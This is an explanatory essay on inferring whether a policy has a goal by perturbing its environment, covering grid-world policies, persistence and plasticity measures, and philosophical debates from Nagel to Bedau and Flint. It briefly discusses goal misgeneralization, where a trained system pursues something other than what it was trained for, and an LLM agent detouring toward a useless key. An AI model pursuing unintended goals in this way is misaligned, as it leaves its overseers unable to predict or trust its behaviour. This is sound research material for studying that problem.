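# Reaching the same outcome in changed environments as evidence that a policy has a goal

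## Judging from behaviour whether a policy pursues a goal

In philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence research, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it aims at some outcome. People routinely attribute goals to one another and to animals, but there is no agreed method for deciding when they are right. One long-standing proposal is to change the circumstances and see whether the system still reaches the same outcome. A commuter who finds the usual road closed takes another and still reaches the office. A parcel on a conveyor belt also reaches its destination every day, but if someone shifts the belt by a metre, the parcel lands on the floor. Since both arrive on an ordinary day, arrival under changed conditions is better evidence of a goal than arrival alone.

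Judging goals from behaviour matters most when we cannot ask the system about its goal, as with an animal, or when its answer would prove little, as with a computer program trained to produce plausible text. Knowing a system's goal helps us predict its behaviour in untested situations in a way that a record of past behaviour alone does not.

### The basic terms

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through square grids towards a target cell. They used standard definitions. The *state* is the agent's current cell, and the *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *transition* rule gives the next state. The agent moves to the neighbouring cell if that cell is open, and stays where it is if a wall is in the way.

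A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for each situation or history. If the layout can change, the situation includes whatever part of it the agent can observe. For example, a policy that turns left when the target is on the left and right when it is on the right stays the same when the target moves, because only its input changes.

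A *goal* is a set of outcomes that an observer takes the policy to be aiming for. The LessWrong wiki entry *Goal-Directedness* similarly describes a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. When some outcomes are better than others, a utility function replaces the set and assigns a number to each outcome.

A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the start state, the obstacles, the layout, the place of the goal or the course of an episode. A *test family* is the set of changed environments, with their weights, in which someone tries the policy. Two different scores then come out of the trials:

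- *Competence* is how often the policy reaches a stated goal across a stated test family. If environment e has weight w(e), and the weights add up to 1, competence is the sum over all e of w(e) × P(π reaches the goal in e).
- *Efficiency* is how directly the policy gets there, compared with the best possible route. In a maze it can be the length of the shortest route divided by the number of steps the policy took.

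Experimenters do not always measure competence and efficiency separately. In their main experiments, Arghal and colleagues stopped each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest route, to filter out runs in which the agent only moved back and forth. This is sensible, but it makes the measure of competence depend partly on efficiency, because an agent that would have arrived late counts as one that never arrived.

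### Looking at behaviour and looking inside

Accounts of what it is to have a goal fall roughly into two groups. Behavioural accounts are based on what a system does across a range of circumstances. Structural accounts, which some researchers call mechanistic, are based on whether the system contains a stored goal or a search process that serves one.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah calls a system goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal. His example is two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One reads the rules and the position and calculates the best move with the minimax algorithm, which assumes best play by the opponent. The other looks its move up in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the calculating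 program still plays perfectly, but the other makes losing moves. This suggests that only the calculating program was trying to win all along, a difference nobody could have seen from their play under the old rules.

The example depends on the minimax player receiving the new rules as an input when the table does not. A larger table, with separate entries for each set of rules, would handle the reversal just as well as the minimax player. Passing one such test therefore rules out a particular table, but the policy could still be a larger one.

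The characterization also needs a limit on what may count as a goal. As Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), every behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that awards 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. Shah thinks human well-being should count as a goal and following one particular policy should not, but he admits that he has no theory of where the line falls. In a maze, we can simply restrict the candidate goals to places or objects that the agent might reach.

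Shah also notes that successfully predicting a system's behaviour from a goal might tell us something about the system, or it might only mean that we know too little about it to have a better model than "it wants to win". We can tell which is true when we find a better model. If knowing how a program learned its moves lets us predict its blunders as well as its successes, we were using the goal only because we lacked that knowledge.

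*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter version of the behavioural idea, in which a system counts as an agent if it would settle on a different policy once its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and because of ice the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Choosing right therefore gives a 70% chance of cheese, and choosing left gives 30%. If the experimenter swaps the odds and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is after cheese will switch to choosing left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly can block it, but the rock doesn't count as an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

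Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can take into account before it settles on a policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. A thermostat fails the condition about learning because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even after someone rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because designers who knew of the rewiring would have built a different device. Once training stops, most trained policies are like the thermostat alone. They will not revise themselves, although training in a different world would have produced a different policy.

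Structural accounts start from a system's internal workings instead of its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and can't be determined from its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

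Behavioural and mechanistic accounts of goals can disagree about the same system. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) gives the example of a maze-solving program that might use good rules of thumb or might search the branching paths systematically. Its behaviour can be the same either way. The essay conjectures that systems which behave as if they had goals also contain them, though this may hold only for complicated goals and varied environments. The conjecture fails in cases of what LessWrong calls implicit goal-directedness, where a policy that maps states directly to actions can repeatedly bring the world to the same end state without representing that state internally.

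Internal search is also an imperfect criterion for having a goal. Shah points out that a program could search through its available actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, which is search without any recognizable goal. Shah also points out that many people pursue goals although no fixed goal is built into the brain. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives they worry about.

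Examining a model's internal activity is also difficult in practice. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the grid's layout from the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. On 11 by 11 grids, a non-linear probe identified the contents of cells with 75.7% accuracy, and a linear one with 39.1%. The model's activity thus contains a rough map, with the agent and the target in approximately the right places. But editing that activity at single layers did not change the model's choice of action, which changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model acts on it.

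Behavioural tests avoid these difficulties but have others. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what it would mean for a mouse to have the goal of eating the cheese, such as whether it would run after a new piece that replaced the old one, or go for the cheese in another grid. They point out that for any goal, a more specific goal fits the same behaviour. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that every measure only captures how well a formal model fits a system. They are right about more specific goals, and no finite set of trials can rule out every such goal. But their conclusion is too strong if it means that the results are a matter of taste. Several of their questions about the mouse describe changes that an experimenter could make, and once the goal and the family of tests are written down, anyone who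 repeats the trials should get the same count.

### Three policies on a 5 by 5 grid

Take an open grid of 5 by 5 cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and a goal tile lies in the top-right corner, at least 8 steps away. Three policies each reach it in exactly 8:

- Policy A plays a fixed sequence, right four times and then up four times, whatever the grid looks like. If it bumps into an edge it stays put and carries on with the sequence.
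- Policy B observes the walls and plans a shortest route to the top-right corner.
- Policy C observes the walls and the tile and plans a shortest route to the tile.

If B and C happen to take the route along the bottom and right edges, all three follow the same path, so we can't tell them apart in the original grid. The numbers of successes in three test families follow, counting each pass over the tile as a success.

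| Perturbation | Environments | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in any cell other than the tile's | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| One wall, in any cell except the start and the tile | 23 | 16 | 23 | 23 |
| Tile in any cell except the start and its old corner | 23 | 7 | 7 | 23 |

Policy A has a perfect record in the first row although it does not use the agent's position. Four steps right from any cell bring the agent to the right-hand edge, and four steps up then bring it to the top. This is inefficient. From the cell directly below the tile, the agent bumps into the edge four times before going up, so it takes 5 steps where 1 would do. Over all 24 starts, policy A takes 140 steps, against 100 for B and C.

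A single wall can distinguish A from B and C. A's route has seven cells between the start and the tile, and a wall in any of them stops the agent short or sends it up the wrong column. A wall in any of the other 16 positions makes no difference. B and C always go round the wall and reach the tile in 8 steps, because the route along the bottom and right edges and the route along the left and top edges share only the start and the tile, so one wall cannot block both.

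Moving the tile separates B from C, which the changes in the first two rows could not do. While the tile stays in the corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the tile" describe the same behaviour, even if a tester tries every starting position with every wall placement. When training produces a capable system that pursues something other than what it was trained for, researchers call it goal misgeneralization.

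The score of 7 for A and B in the last row may also be misleading, because neither policy responds to the tile. Any shortest route between the two corners crosses seven cells on the way, and the tile is sometimes in one of them, so both policies succeed 30% of the time by coincidence. If success required the agent to finish on the tile, A and B would both score 0, and C would still score 23.

The choice of weights can hide these differences between the policies. With equal weight on the three rows, competence is 67% for A, 77% for B and 100% for C. A tester who puts 90% of the weight on changes of start and 5% on each of the other two rows gets 95%, 97% and 100%, and might reasonably report that the policies are about equally good at reaching the tile.

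A's perfect record from 24 starts depended on the tile being in a corner. Some writers call success from many starting points plasticity. If the tile is moved to the centre of the grid and A's fixed sequence is changed to right, right, up, up, A still takes the shortest possible route from the bottom-left corner. But it now succeeds from only 4 of the 24 possible starts: that corner, the two cells above it, and the cell immediately to the left of the tile. A planner that heads for the tile would succeed from all 24. In the first version, the edges of the grid blocked every surplus step, so the agent ended in the right place. The centre has no edge beside it to stop the agent from overshooting.

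What a test shows therefore depends on what the tester changes. Changing the starting position gave the tester no information while the tile was in the corner, but a good deal once it was in the centre. A tester can use walls to distinguish a fixed sequence from a planner, and can move the tile to distinguish planners with different targets. Policy C itself would fail the kind of change that Kenton and colleagues have in mind. If someone swapped the left and right controls and C kept planning as before, it would reach the tile in the top-right corner only from the four cells directly below it, where it never needs to move sideways.

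Real experiments have the same limits. Arghal and colleagues tried four changes that leave a maze exactly as hard as before: reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, exchanging start and target, and transposing it, which swaps rows with columns. On the 5 by 5 grid, any one of these changes would catch both A and B. Transposing that grid flips it about the diagonal from top-left to bottom-right, which has the same effect as exchanging the start and the tile. The language model in their experiment showed no statistically significant difference on any measure under any of the four changes, which is fair evidence against a fixed habit of heading in one direction.

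The researchers then placed a key on the grid, but it opened nothing. The model still reached the target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect the model learned in training that keys in games usually mean progress. Reflecting or rotating the original mazes could not have revealed this behaviour, because none of them contained a key.

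## Persistence and plasticity as measurable signs of a goal

The modern idea of testing for a goal by changing the circumstances comes partly from weapons research. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one.

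### From negative feedback to Nagel's analysis

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input, leaving aside its internal structure. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not because, although its maker had a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, its movement has no such final condition.

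The main contribution of Rosenblueth and colleagues was to connect purpose with negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise go past it. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for this, since no signal from the frog could reach the snake's muscles in time to change the strike. Feedback doesn't guarantee success. A machine that follows a moving light and corrects too strongly will swing more and more widely until it misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

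Later writers put less weight on the signal. Lee and McShea (2020) summarize two of them in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, required behavioural flexibility, meaning that the system modifies its behaviour with respect to its target in order to reach it. R. B. Braithwaite, in 1953, required movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Braithwaite's requirement is close to the idea of a test family, because he had in mind different environmental conditions and not only different starting points, as Matthew Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) explains.

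The philosopher Ernest Nagel combined these requirements. In his analysis, a goal-directed system can reach its goal along alternative paths, and its parts adjust to disturbances. Suppose the system is in its goal state and one part changes in a way that would, on its own, take the system out of that state. Nagel calls this change a primary variation. The system is "directively organized" if its other parts then change so that it stays in the goal state or moves back towards it. One of his examples is the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90%. If someone drinks a litre of water, the kidneys remove more water. The definition does not require a particular mechanism, and it allows for degrees because some systems can compensate for a wider range of variations than others.

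The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that such processes are goal-directed because an evolved program guides them, and that feedback only makes them more precise. Nagel objected that nobody can see the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. He is right, but the behavioural tests still count as evidence. Even if Mayr is correct about what a goal is, we may still have to disturb the system to find out whether it has one.

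### Two tests for a torpedo

Lee and McShea use a homing torpedo to explain the difference between persistence and plasticity. The torpedo is persistent if it turns back towards the target ship after the sounds of passing whales have drawn it off course and the whales have gone. It is plastic if it finds a course to the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or from the west.

If the torpedo's next move depends only on where it is, pushing it to a new place in the middle of a run is the same as starting it there. The two tests differ for a system whose next move depends on its past, such as an agent following the fixed sequence of four steps right and four steps up. That agent reached the corner of the 5 by 5 grid from every start, but a push one cell to the left on its way up makes it finish in the wrong column.

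### Measuring persistence

Lee and McShea define persistence as bias towards the goal. They count the moves that bring the entity nearer to the goal, which they call good moves, and compare their share with what chance alone would produce:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N counts all the entity's moves and G counts only the good ones. R is the chance that something moving at random in the same place would make a good move. The numerator is the excess over chance and the denominator is the largest possible excess, so P is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is good. On an open line, half of all random moves are good, so R is 0.5 and the formula reduces to P = 2G/N − 1.

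Here are six invented runs on such a line. The entity moves one unit at a time and stops when it reaches the goal.

| Run | Starting distance | Moves towards the goal | Moves away | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Altogether, 24 of the 30 moves are good, so G/N is 0.8 and persistence is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

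On a grid, R depends on the position. For an entity that moves along grid lines, R is 1/2 where two of the four possible moves lead nearer to the goal, and 1/4 where only one does, as in an open place directly in line with the goal. In a corner, both available moves may lead nearer to the goal. R is then 1 and persistence is undefined, because even a random walker could not have moved away. Lee and McShea therefore calculate persistence separately for regions where conditions are roughly the same. To get one figure for a mixed region, they average R over the moves the entity made there.

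The formula does not include a disturbance. Lee and McShea say that the nature and effect of the disturbance do not matter, and that persistence can be understood as the tendency to move towards the goal from any point. This makes the measure easy to apply to recordings of undisturbed movement, but it loses part of the original idea. If nobody pushed it, the fixed sequence on the 5 by 5 grid would count as perfectly persistent, because it makes only good moves from the bottom-left corner.

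### Why arrival is not enough

Some of a random walker's moves lead towards the goal by chance, and Lee and McShea introduced R to discount them. They also point out that a random walker on an unbounded line or plane eventually reaches the goal. The same is true on any finite grid with an open route to the goal from every cell, so a random walker's competence on such a grid is 100% if the number of steps is unlimited.

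A corridor of nine cells shows how much difference the correction makes. A random walker starts at the closed end, and the goal is the cell at the other end. The walker moves left or right with equal probability, except at the closed end, where it can only move towards the goal. It reaches the goal in 64 steps on average, with 36 steps towards the goal and 28 away from it. If we ignored the wall and set R to 0.5 everywhere, persistence would be 0.125, even though the walker pays no attention to the goal. But 8 of the 36 steps towards the goal happen at the closed end, where no other step is possible. If we exclude those, 28 of the remaining 56 steps are towards the goal, and persistence is exactly 0.

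### Measuring plasticity

Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how quickly an entity's path lengthens as it starts farther from the goal. They don't count the starting points from which it succeeds, because even a random walker arrives eventually. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of path length against starting distance. If an entity always heads straight for the goal, each extra unit of starting distance adds one unit to its path, so its slope and plasticity are both 1. Wandering makes the slope steeper and plasticity lower.

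The appendix to their paper describes how the experimenter groups the runs by starting distance, takes the median path length of each group, and fits a straight line through zero. The median is better than the mean because a path can't be shorter than the starting distance but can be any amount longer, so a few long detours would distort the mean. In the invented runs, the medians are 4 for a starting distance of 2 and 6 for a starting distance of 4. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of (2 × 4 + 4 × 6) / (2² + 4²) = 1.6, and plasticity is 1/1.6, or about 0.63.

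Forcing the regression line through zero keeps the fixed sequence from scoring better than a perfect planner. The sequence wastes the most steps when it starts close to the corner, so its path length grows slowly with distance. An ordinary regression over its 24 starts has a slope of 0.625, which would give a plasticity of 1.6. With the line through zero, the slope is about 1.2 and plasticity is 0.83.

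Plasticity is not corrected for chance. Lee and McShea compare the entity with a perfect seeker rather than a random walker because, they argue, the path lengths of random walks in open space vary too much to give a stable slope. In the corridor, however, a random walker has a definite average path length from each cell, and these averages give it a plasticity of about 0.1. A low positive value therefore does not show sensitivity to the goal. Lee and McShea acknowledge that plasticity should ideally account for the structure of the space, but leave this for later work.

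### Bacteria in a gradient and a finger on a hot plate

For their first demonstration, Lee and McShea analysed recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them increased steadily from one end to the other. *E. coli* swim in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn them in a random direction, and their runs last longer when they are swimming towards a higher concentration. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second, counted a move up the gradient as good, and divided the channel into 11 bands.

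In the nine bands away from the ends, persistence was between 0.03 and 0.05. In one typical band, 13,283 of 25,808 moves (51.5%) were good. The bias is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared in all nine bands, each with more than 23,000 moves. Persistence in the two end bands was −0.01 and 0.16, probably because the recordings there lost some tracks more often than others.

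Lee and McShea measured plasticity by drawing an imaginary goal line across the channel, on a scale where 0 is the highest concentration. With the line at position 300, the slope was 1.40 and plasticity was 0.71. With the line at position 100, the slope was 1.99 and plasticity was 0.50. But they could only use bacteria that crossed the line while the camera was following them, which probably explains much of the high score. If a bacterium took equal steps with a bias of 0.04, its path would average 25 times its starting distance from the line. Medians are lower than averages in such cases, and real steps are not equal, but a slope of 1.4 is still surprisingly low. Even if bacteria swam at random, a few would cross the line early and so have short paths. Lee and McShea note that short paths were more likely to enter the data, but they see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope,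 which seems too optimistic.

In the second demonstration, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate with a 17 by 9 grid, its neighbouring points about 2.5 cm apart. The source was in a new place in each of the 40 runs. The person always started from the centre and moved one finger along the grid lines until it reached the source. On average, the person first felt warmth about 3.9 units away.

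The highest persistence values, 0.71 and 1.00, came from more than 15 units away, but they are based on only nine moves, and Lee and McShea attribute them to the small sample and the edges of the plate. At shorter distances, persistence was highest close to the source. Between 1 and 2 units away, 89 of 136 moves (65%) were good, compared with 38% expected by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.44. In the next two bands, persistence was 0.39 and 0.48. Between 4 and 12 units away, where there was usually no warmth to feel, it was still between 0.09 and 0.26. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to move away from them, towards unexplored parts. An entity can therefore have a positive score even when it has no information about where the goal is.

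The person's plasticity was only 0.18, from a slope of 5.67. Much of the extra path must have come from searching before there was any warmth to follow. The method also lowers the person's score slightly, because it measures the starting distance in a straight line but the path in steps along the grid. Even a perfect route to a source on a diagonal from the centre would have scored only 0.71.

### Degrees, components and the missing cut-off

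Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. The person's persistence changed with the distance from the heat, and everyday cases, such as moths flying towards a light, also seem to vary in strength. Nagel and Braithwaite had already accepted that persistence and plasticity come in degrees. Tugby's book lists the 2020 paper and Babcock's (2023) work as recent developments of that idea.

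They also argue that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. They imagine one person who always has the goal in mind but zigzags towards it, and another who mostly drifts but occasionally makes rapid progress. Suppose the first person's steps are each 5 mm long and bring him 1 mm nearer to a goal several metres away. All his moves are good, so his persistence is 1, but his plasticity is only about 0.2. Suppose that for every 10 metres of progress the second person takes 10 steps of one metre straight towards the goal and 90 steps of one centimetre, half of them towards it and half away. Then 55 of her 100 moves are good, so her persistence is 0.1, but her path is only 9% longer than a straight line, so her plasticity is about 0.92.

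The example works because the steps differ in length or direction. When every step is one unit along a line and every run ends at the goal, good moves minus bad moves equals the starting distance. Persistence is then the total starting distance divided by the total path length, which is 18/30, or 0.6, in the six invented runs. Persistence can hardly differ much from plasticity in this case. Lee and McShea also cite their data, in which the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had high persistence and low plasticity. These data are weaker support than the thought experiment, because the bacteria's plasticity came from a selected group and the person's plasticity included the blind part of the search.

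Lee and McShea decline to set a threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, though they don't rule out that someone will find one. They designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and wanted to postpone the search for necessary and sufficient conditions, on which philosophers had reached no consensus. The values also depend heavily on the set-up, so Lee and McShea advise against comparing the person with the bacteria. They suggest comparing systems under similar conditions, such as two related species of migrating bird or successive generations of floor-sweeping robot.

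Caution about persistence and plasticity is justified because a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl could score well on both, and the experimenter has to specify a goal before calculating either. For bacteria that start beyond position 300, a move up the gradient counts as good whether the goal line is at 300 or at 100, so we can't use persistence to determine which of the two they are heading for, if either.

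### Goals that are missing or impossible

Both measures need a goal with a location. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people search for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail. No signal from the Grail can correct a knight's course, so an account based on feedback from the goal seems to imply that he isn't looking for it. A related difficulty arises when the goal exists but remains out of reach. In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits the goals of catching a mouse and catching a bird equally well.

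The best reply is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it and keep chasing it around obstacles. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, credits the philosopher Andrew Woodfield with observing that the theory needs such conditional statements, but warns that the obvious versions either run into counterexamples or become empty. The reply may therefore fail as a definition, but it is still a useful guide to experiment, because we can release a mouse one day and a bird the next.

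The same reply works for the Grail if the corrections can come from evidence about the goal instead of from the goal itself. A torpedo in an empty sea will still turn towards a recording of a ship's engines. Similarly, if the knight hears that the Grail is in the north, we can see whether he heads north from wherever he is and changes direction when a better report arrives. We would then be measuring persistence and plasticity relative to where he believes the Grail is. This requires some idea of his beliefs as well as his behaviour, but we can control which reports he hears.

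Impossible goals are a harder case. In 1984 Douglas Ehring objected that Nagel requires a goal-directed system to be capable of finding the combination of adjustments that achieves its goal, and no such combination exists for an impossible goal. For example, someone may spend years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Conditional statements don't help much. On the standard logic, "if there were a construction, she would find it" is automatically true because there could not be a construction, and it is just as true of someone who never tried.

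A system can make progress towards a goal it will never reach. For example, a refrigerator's controller might aim for absolute zero, a temperature that no finite process can attain. Plasticity is undefined because no path reaches the target. But we can still calculate persistence, since Lee and McShea's measure applies to changes of temperature as well as to movement in space, and we can let in some heat to see whether the temperature starts to fall again. We can't learn from this test whether the target is absolute zero or a thousandth of a degree above it. Controllers with these two targets would behave the same way until the temperature reached a thousandth of a degree, when only one would stop cooling.

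## Why a ball in a bowl passes the same test

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back. A pendulum slowed by friction and air resistance also comes to rest at its lowest point, wherever it starts and however often gusts of wind disturb it. Few people would say that either has a goal, even though both are plastic, meaning they reach the same state from many starting points, and persistent, meaning they return to that state after a push.

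The marble also scores respectably on Lee and McShea's measures. Suppose it rolls back and forth through the bottom, and each swing carries it half as far up the other side. Released 8 cm from the bottom, it rolls 8 cm in, 4 cm out, 4 cm back, 2 cm out and so on, for a total of 24 cm, of which 16 cm are towards the bottom. If every millimetre counts as a move, persistence is (2/3 − 1/2) / (1/2), or 1/3. The path is always three times the starting distance, so plasticity is also 1/3. In a bowl of honey, where the marble would creep to the bottom without overshooting, both would be 1.

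### The objection and two quick replies

Three claims are in conflict:

1. If a system reaches the same state from many starting points and returns to it after many kinds of push, that state is its goal.
2. A marble in a bowl does this with respect to the bottom.
3. A marble in a bowl has no goal.

The second claim is a fact of physics, so one of the others must be rejected. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the search for a condition that excludes cases like the ball in a bowl.

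We could drop the third claim and grant the marble a goal. Nagel refused to, because almost every process would then count as goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a faulty system would have the wrong goal, so a thermostat stuck at 30°C would be aiming at 30°C. Bedau's point is weaker, at least for trained policies, because researchers use "goal misgeneralization" to mean that a system has come to pursue the wrong thing.

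Another reply is that a state is a goal only if people take an interest in it. Bedau objects that, if this were true, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were humans. Bedau also argues that undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody cares about, and that caring a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

### Bedau's pendulums

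That leaves the first claim, which may need an extra condition. Nagel thought that a homing torpedo differs from a ball in a bowl because several of the torpedo's parts respond in turn to correct a deviation. He tried to capture this difference by requiring the variables that govern the system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, each can take any value regardless of the others. He did not make clear which variables he meant, and Bedau tries each possibility.

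Suppose the test only requires that a system's movement depend on two independent variables. This excludes the marble and the simple pendulum. But a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature would qualify, because its movement depends on both gravity and temperature, and neither determines the other. A pendulum hanging under a balloon would also qualify, because gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises, and the balloon's height depends on the air pressure. Neither the rubber band nor the balloon gives the pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums would qualify too, since factors such as air resistance vary independently of gravity.

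Temperature and air pressure do not bring a pendulum's bob back to rest, so we might count only restoring forces and require two independent ones. The system that controls the water in our blood passes, because the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also passes, because gravity and the magnet both pull the bob back to rest.

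Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude both the magnetic pendulum and a standard example of a goal-directed system, the regulation of water in the blood. Gravity and magnetism do not work together in the pendulum, and the kidneys and muscles aren't coordinated either, since each responds only to the water concentration.

Requiring the forces that deflect a system to be independent of those that restore it would not distinguish a pendulum from a goal-directed system. The two forces are dependent in a pendulum because one balances the other, but they are also dependent in any goal-directed system in working order. For example, the kidneys remove more water when someone drinks more.

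Nagel responded to this difficulty by making an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread apart as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the balance depends on how the engine is built and not only on the laws of nature. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because nothing brings it back if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides.

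Bedau also considers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's suggestion that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. As a counterexample, Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The link is very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

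These examples show that complexity is not enough. They are less convincing support for Bedau's stronger conclusion that a system's causal dynamics never determine whether it has a goal. Each example relies on the judgement that adding one more part cannot turn a pendulum into a goal-directed system. Applied to every step, that judgement would also imply that no series of changes could turn a pendulum into a homing torpedo, but an engineer with enough parts could do it. The pendulums may lack a particular arrangement of parts that none of the six conditions describes.

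### Whether a goal requires value

Bedau argues that equilibrium systems are not goal-directed when their return to equilibrium is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble settling in a bowl need not benefit anyone. By "value" he means being good for something that has interests of its own, regardless of what anyone else thinks. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs water to persist.

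Bedau's best evidence is two cases where the marble and bowl stay physically the same but gain a function and become part of a goal-directed system. In one, they form an organ that gives a creature its sense of balance. In the other, people place them on surfaces to test how stable the surfaces are. Bedau argues that the complexity added by the creature or the people doesn't alone explain the difference, since a complex solar system can contain equilibrium systems without having a goal.

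His reply is compatible with a more specific explanation. If the marble gets stuck, the person using it will tap the bowl or fetch another marble, and nothing in a solar system does anything similar. The system that includes the person passes tests that the marble alone would fail, which may be why we attribute a goal to it.

Value is also an awkward requirement for judging trained systems. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested made detours for a useless key. Nobody benefited from this or had intended the model to collect the key, but a tester would want to know that the model was heading for it. Bedau concedes in a note that the behaviour need not be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. That covers a torpedo that sinks the wrong ship, but it doesn't seem to cover the model's detours for the key.

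Bedau holds that value is necessary for a goal but accepts that it is not sufficient. A river that fills a town's reservoir benefits the town, but it is only running downhill. If he is right that value is necessary, a test that changes starting points or obstacles cannot establish a goal by itself, because the marble moves the same way whether or not anyone benefits.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that persistence alone is not enough for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. These systems differ in the origin of the standard they maintain. A user or designer gives a thermostat its purpose, while the parts of an organism help to maintain the organism they depend on. A marble does nothing to maintain its bowl, so it clearly fails this test. The test is less useful for a trained policy, because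 knowing that the policy's standards came from outside would not tell us whether it was heading for the corner or the tile.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama keep the idea that goals are attractors, meaning states towards which a system tends, but treat them as temporary. To be goal-directed, the system must also begin an action in relation to the goal, compensate for disturbances along the way, and end the action meaningfully, by registering success and moving on, persisting, or giving up. A marble compensates for disturbances, but it stops at the bottom of the bowl only because its energy has run out. Unlike value, a meaningful ending is something an experimenter could look for, for example by giving an animal the food it is searching for and seeing whether it stops searching.

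### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (2020), by the AI researcher Alex Flint, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley meets this definition, and Flint deliberately accepts that it does.

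One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong one. With the step size in Flint's code, any new guess between 0 and 15 leads back to the square root of 2. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, and after a guess of 100 the numbers grow without limit. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint describes, since he includes every number the computer can store.

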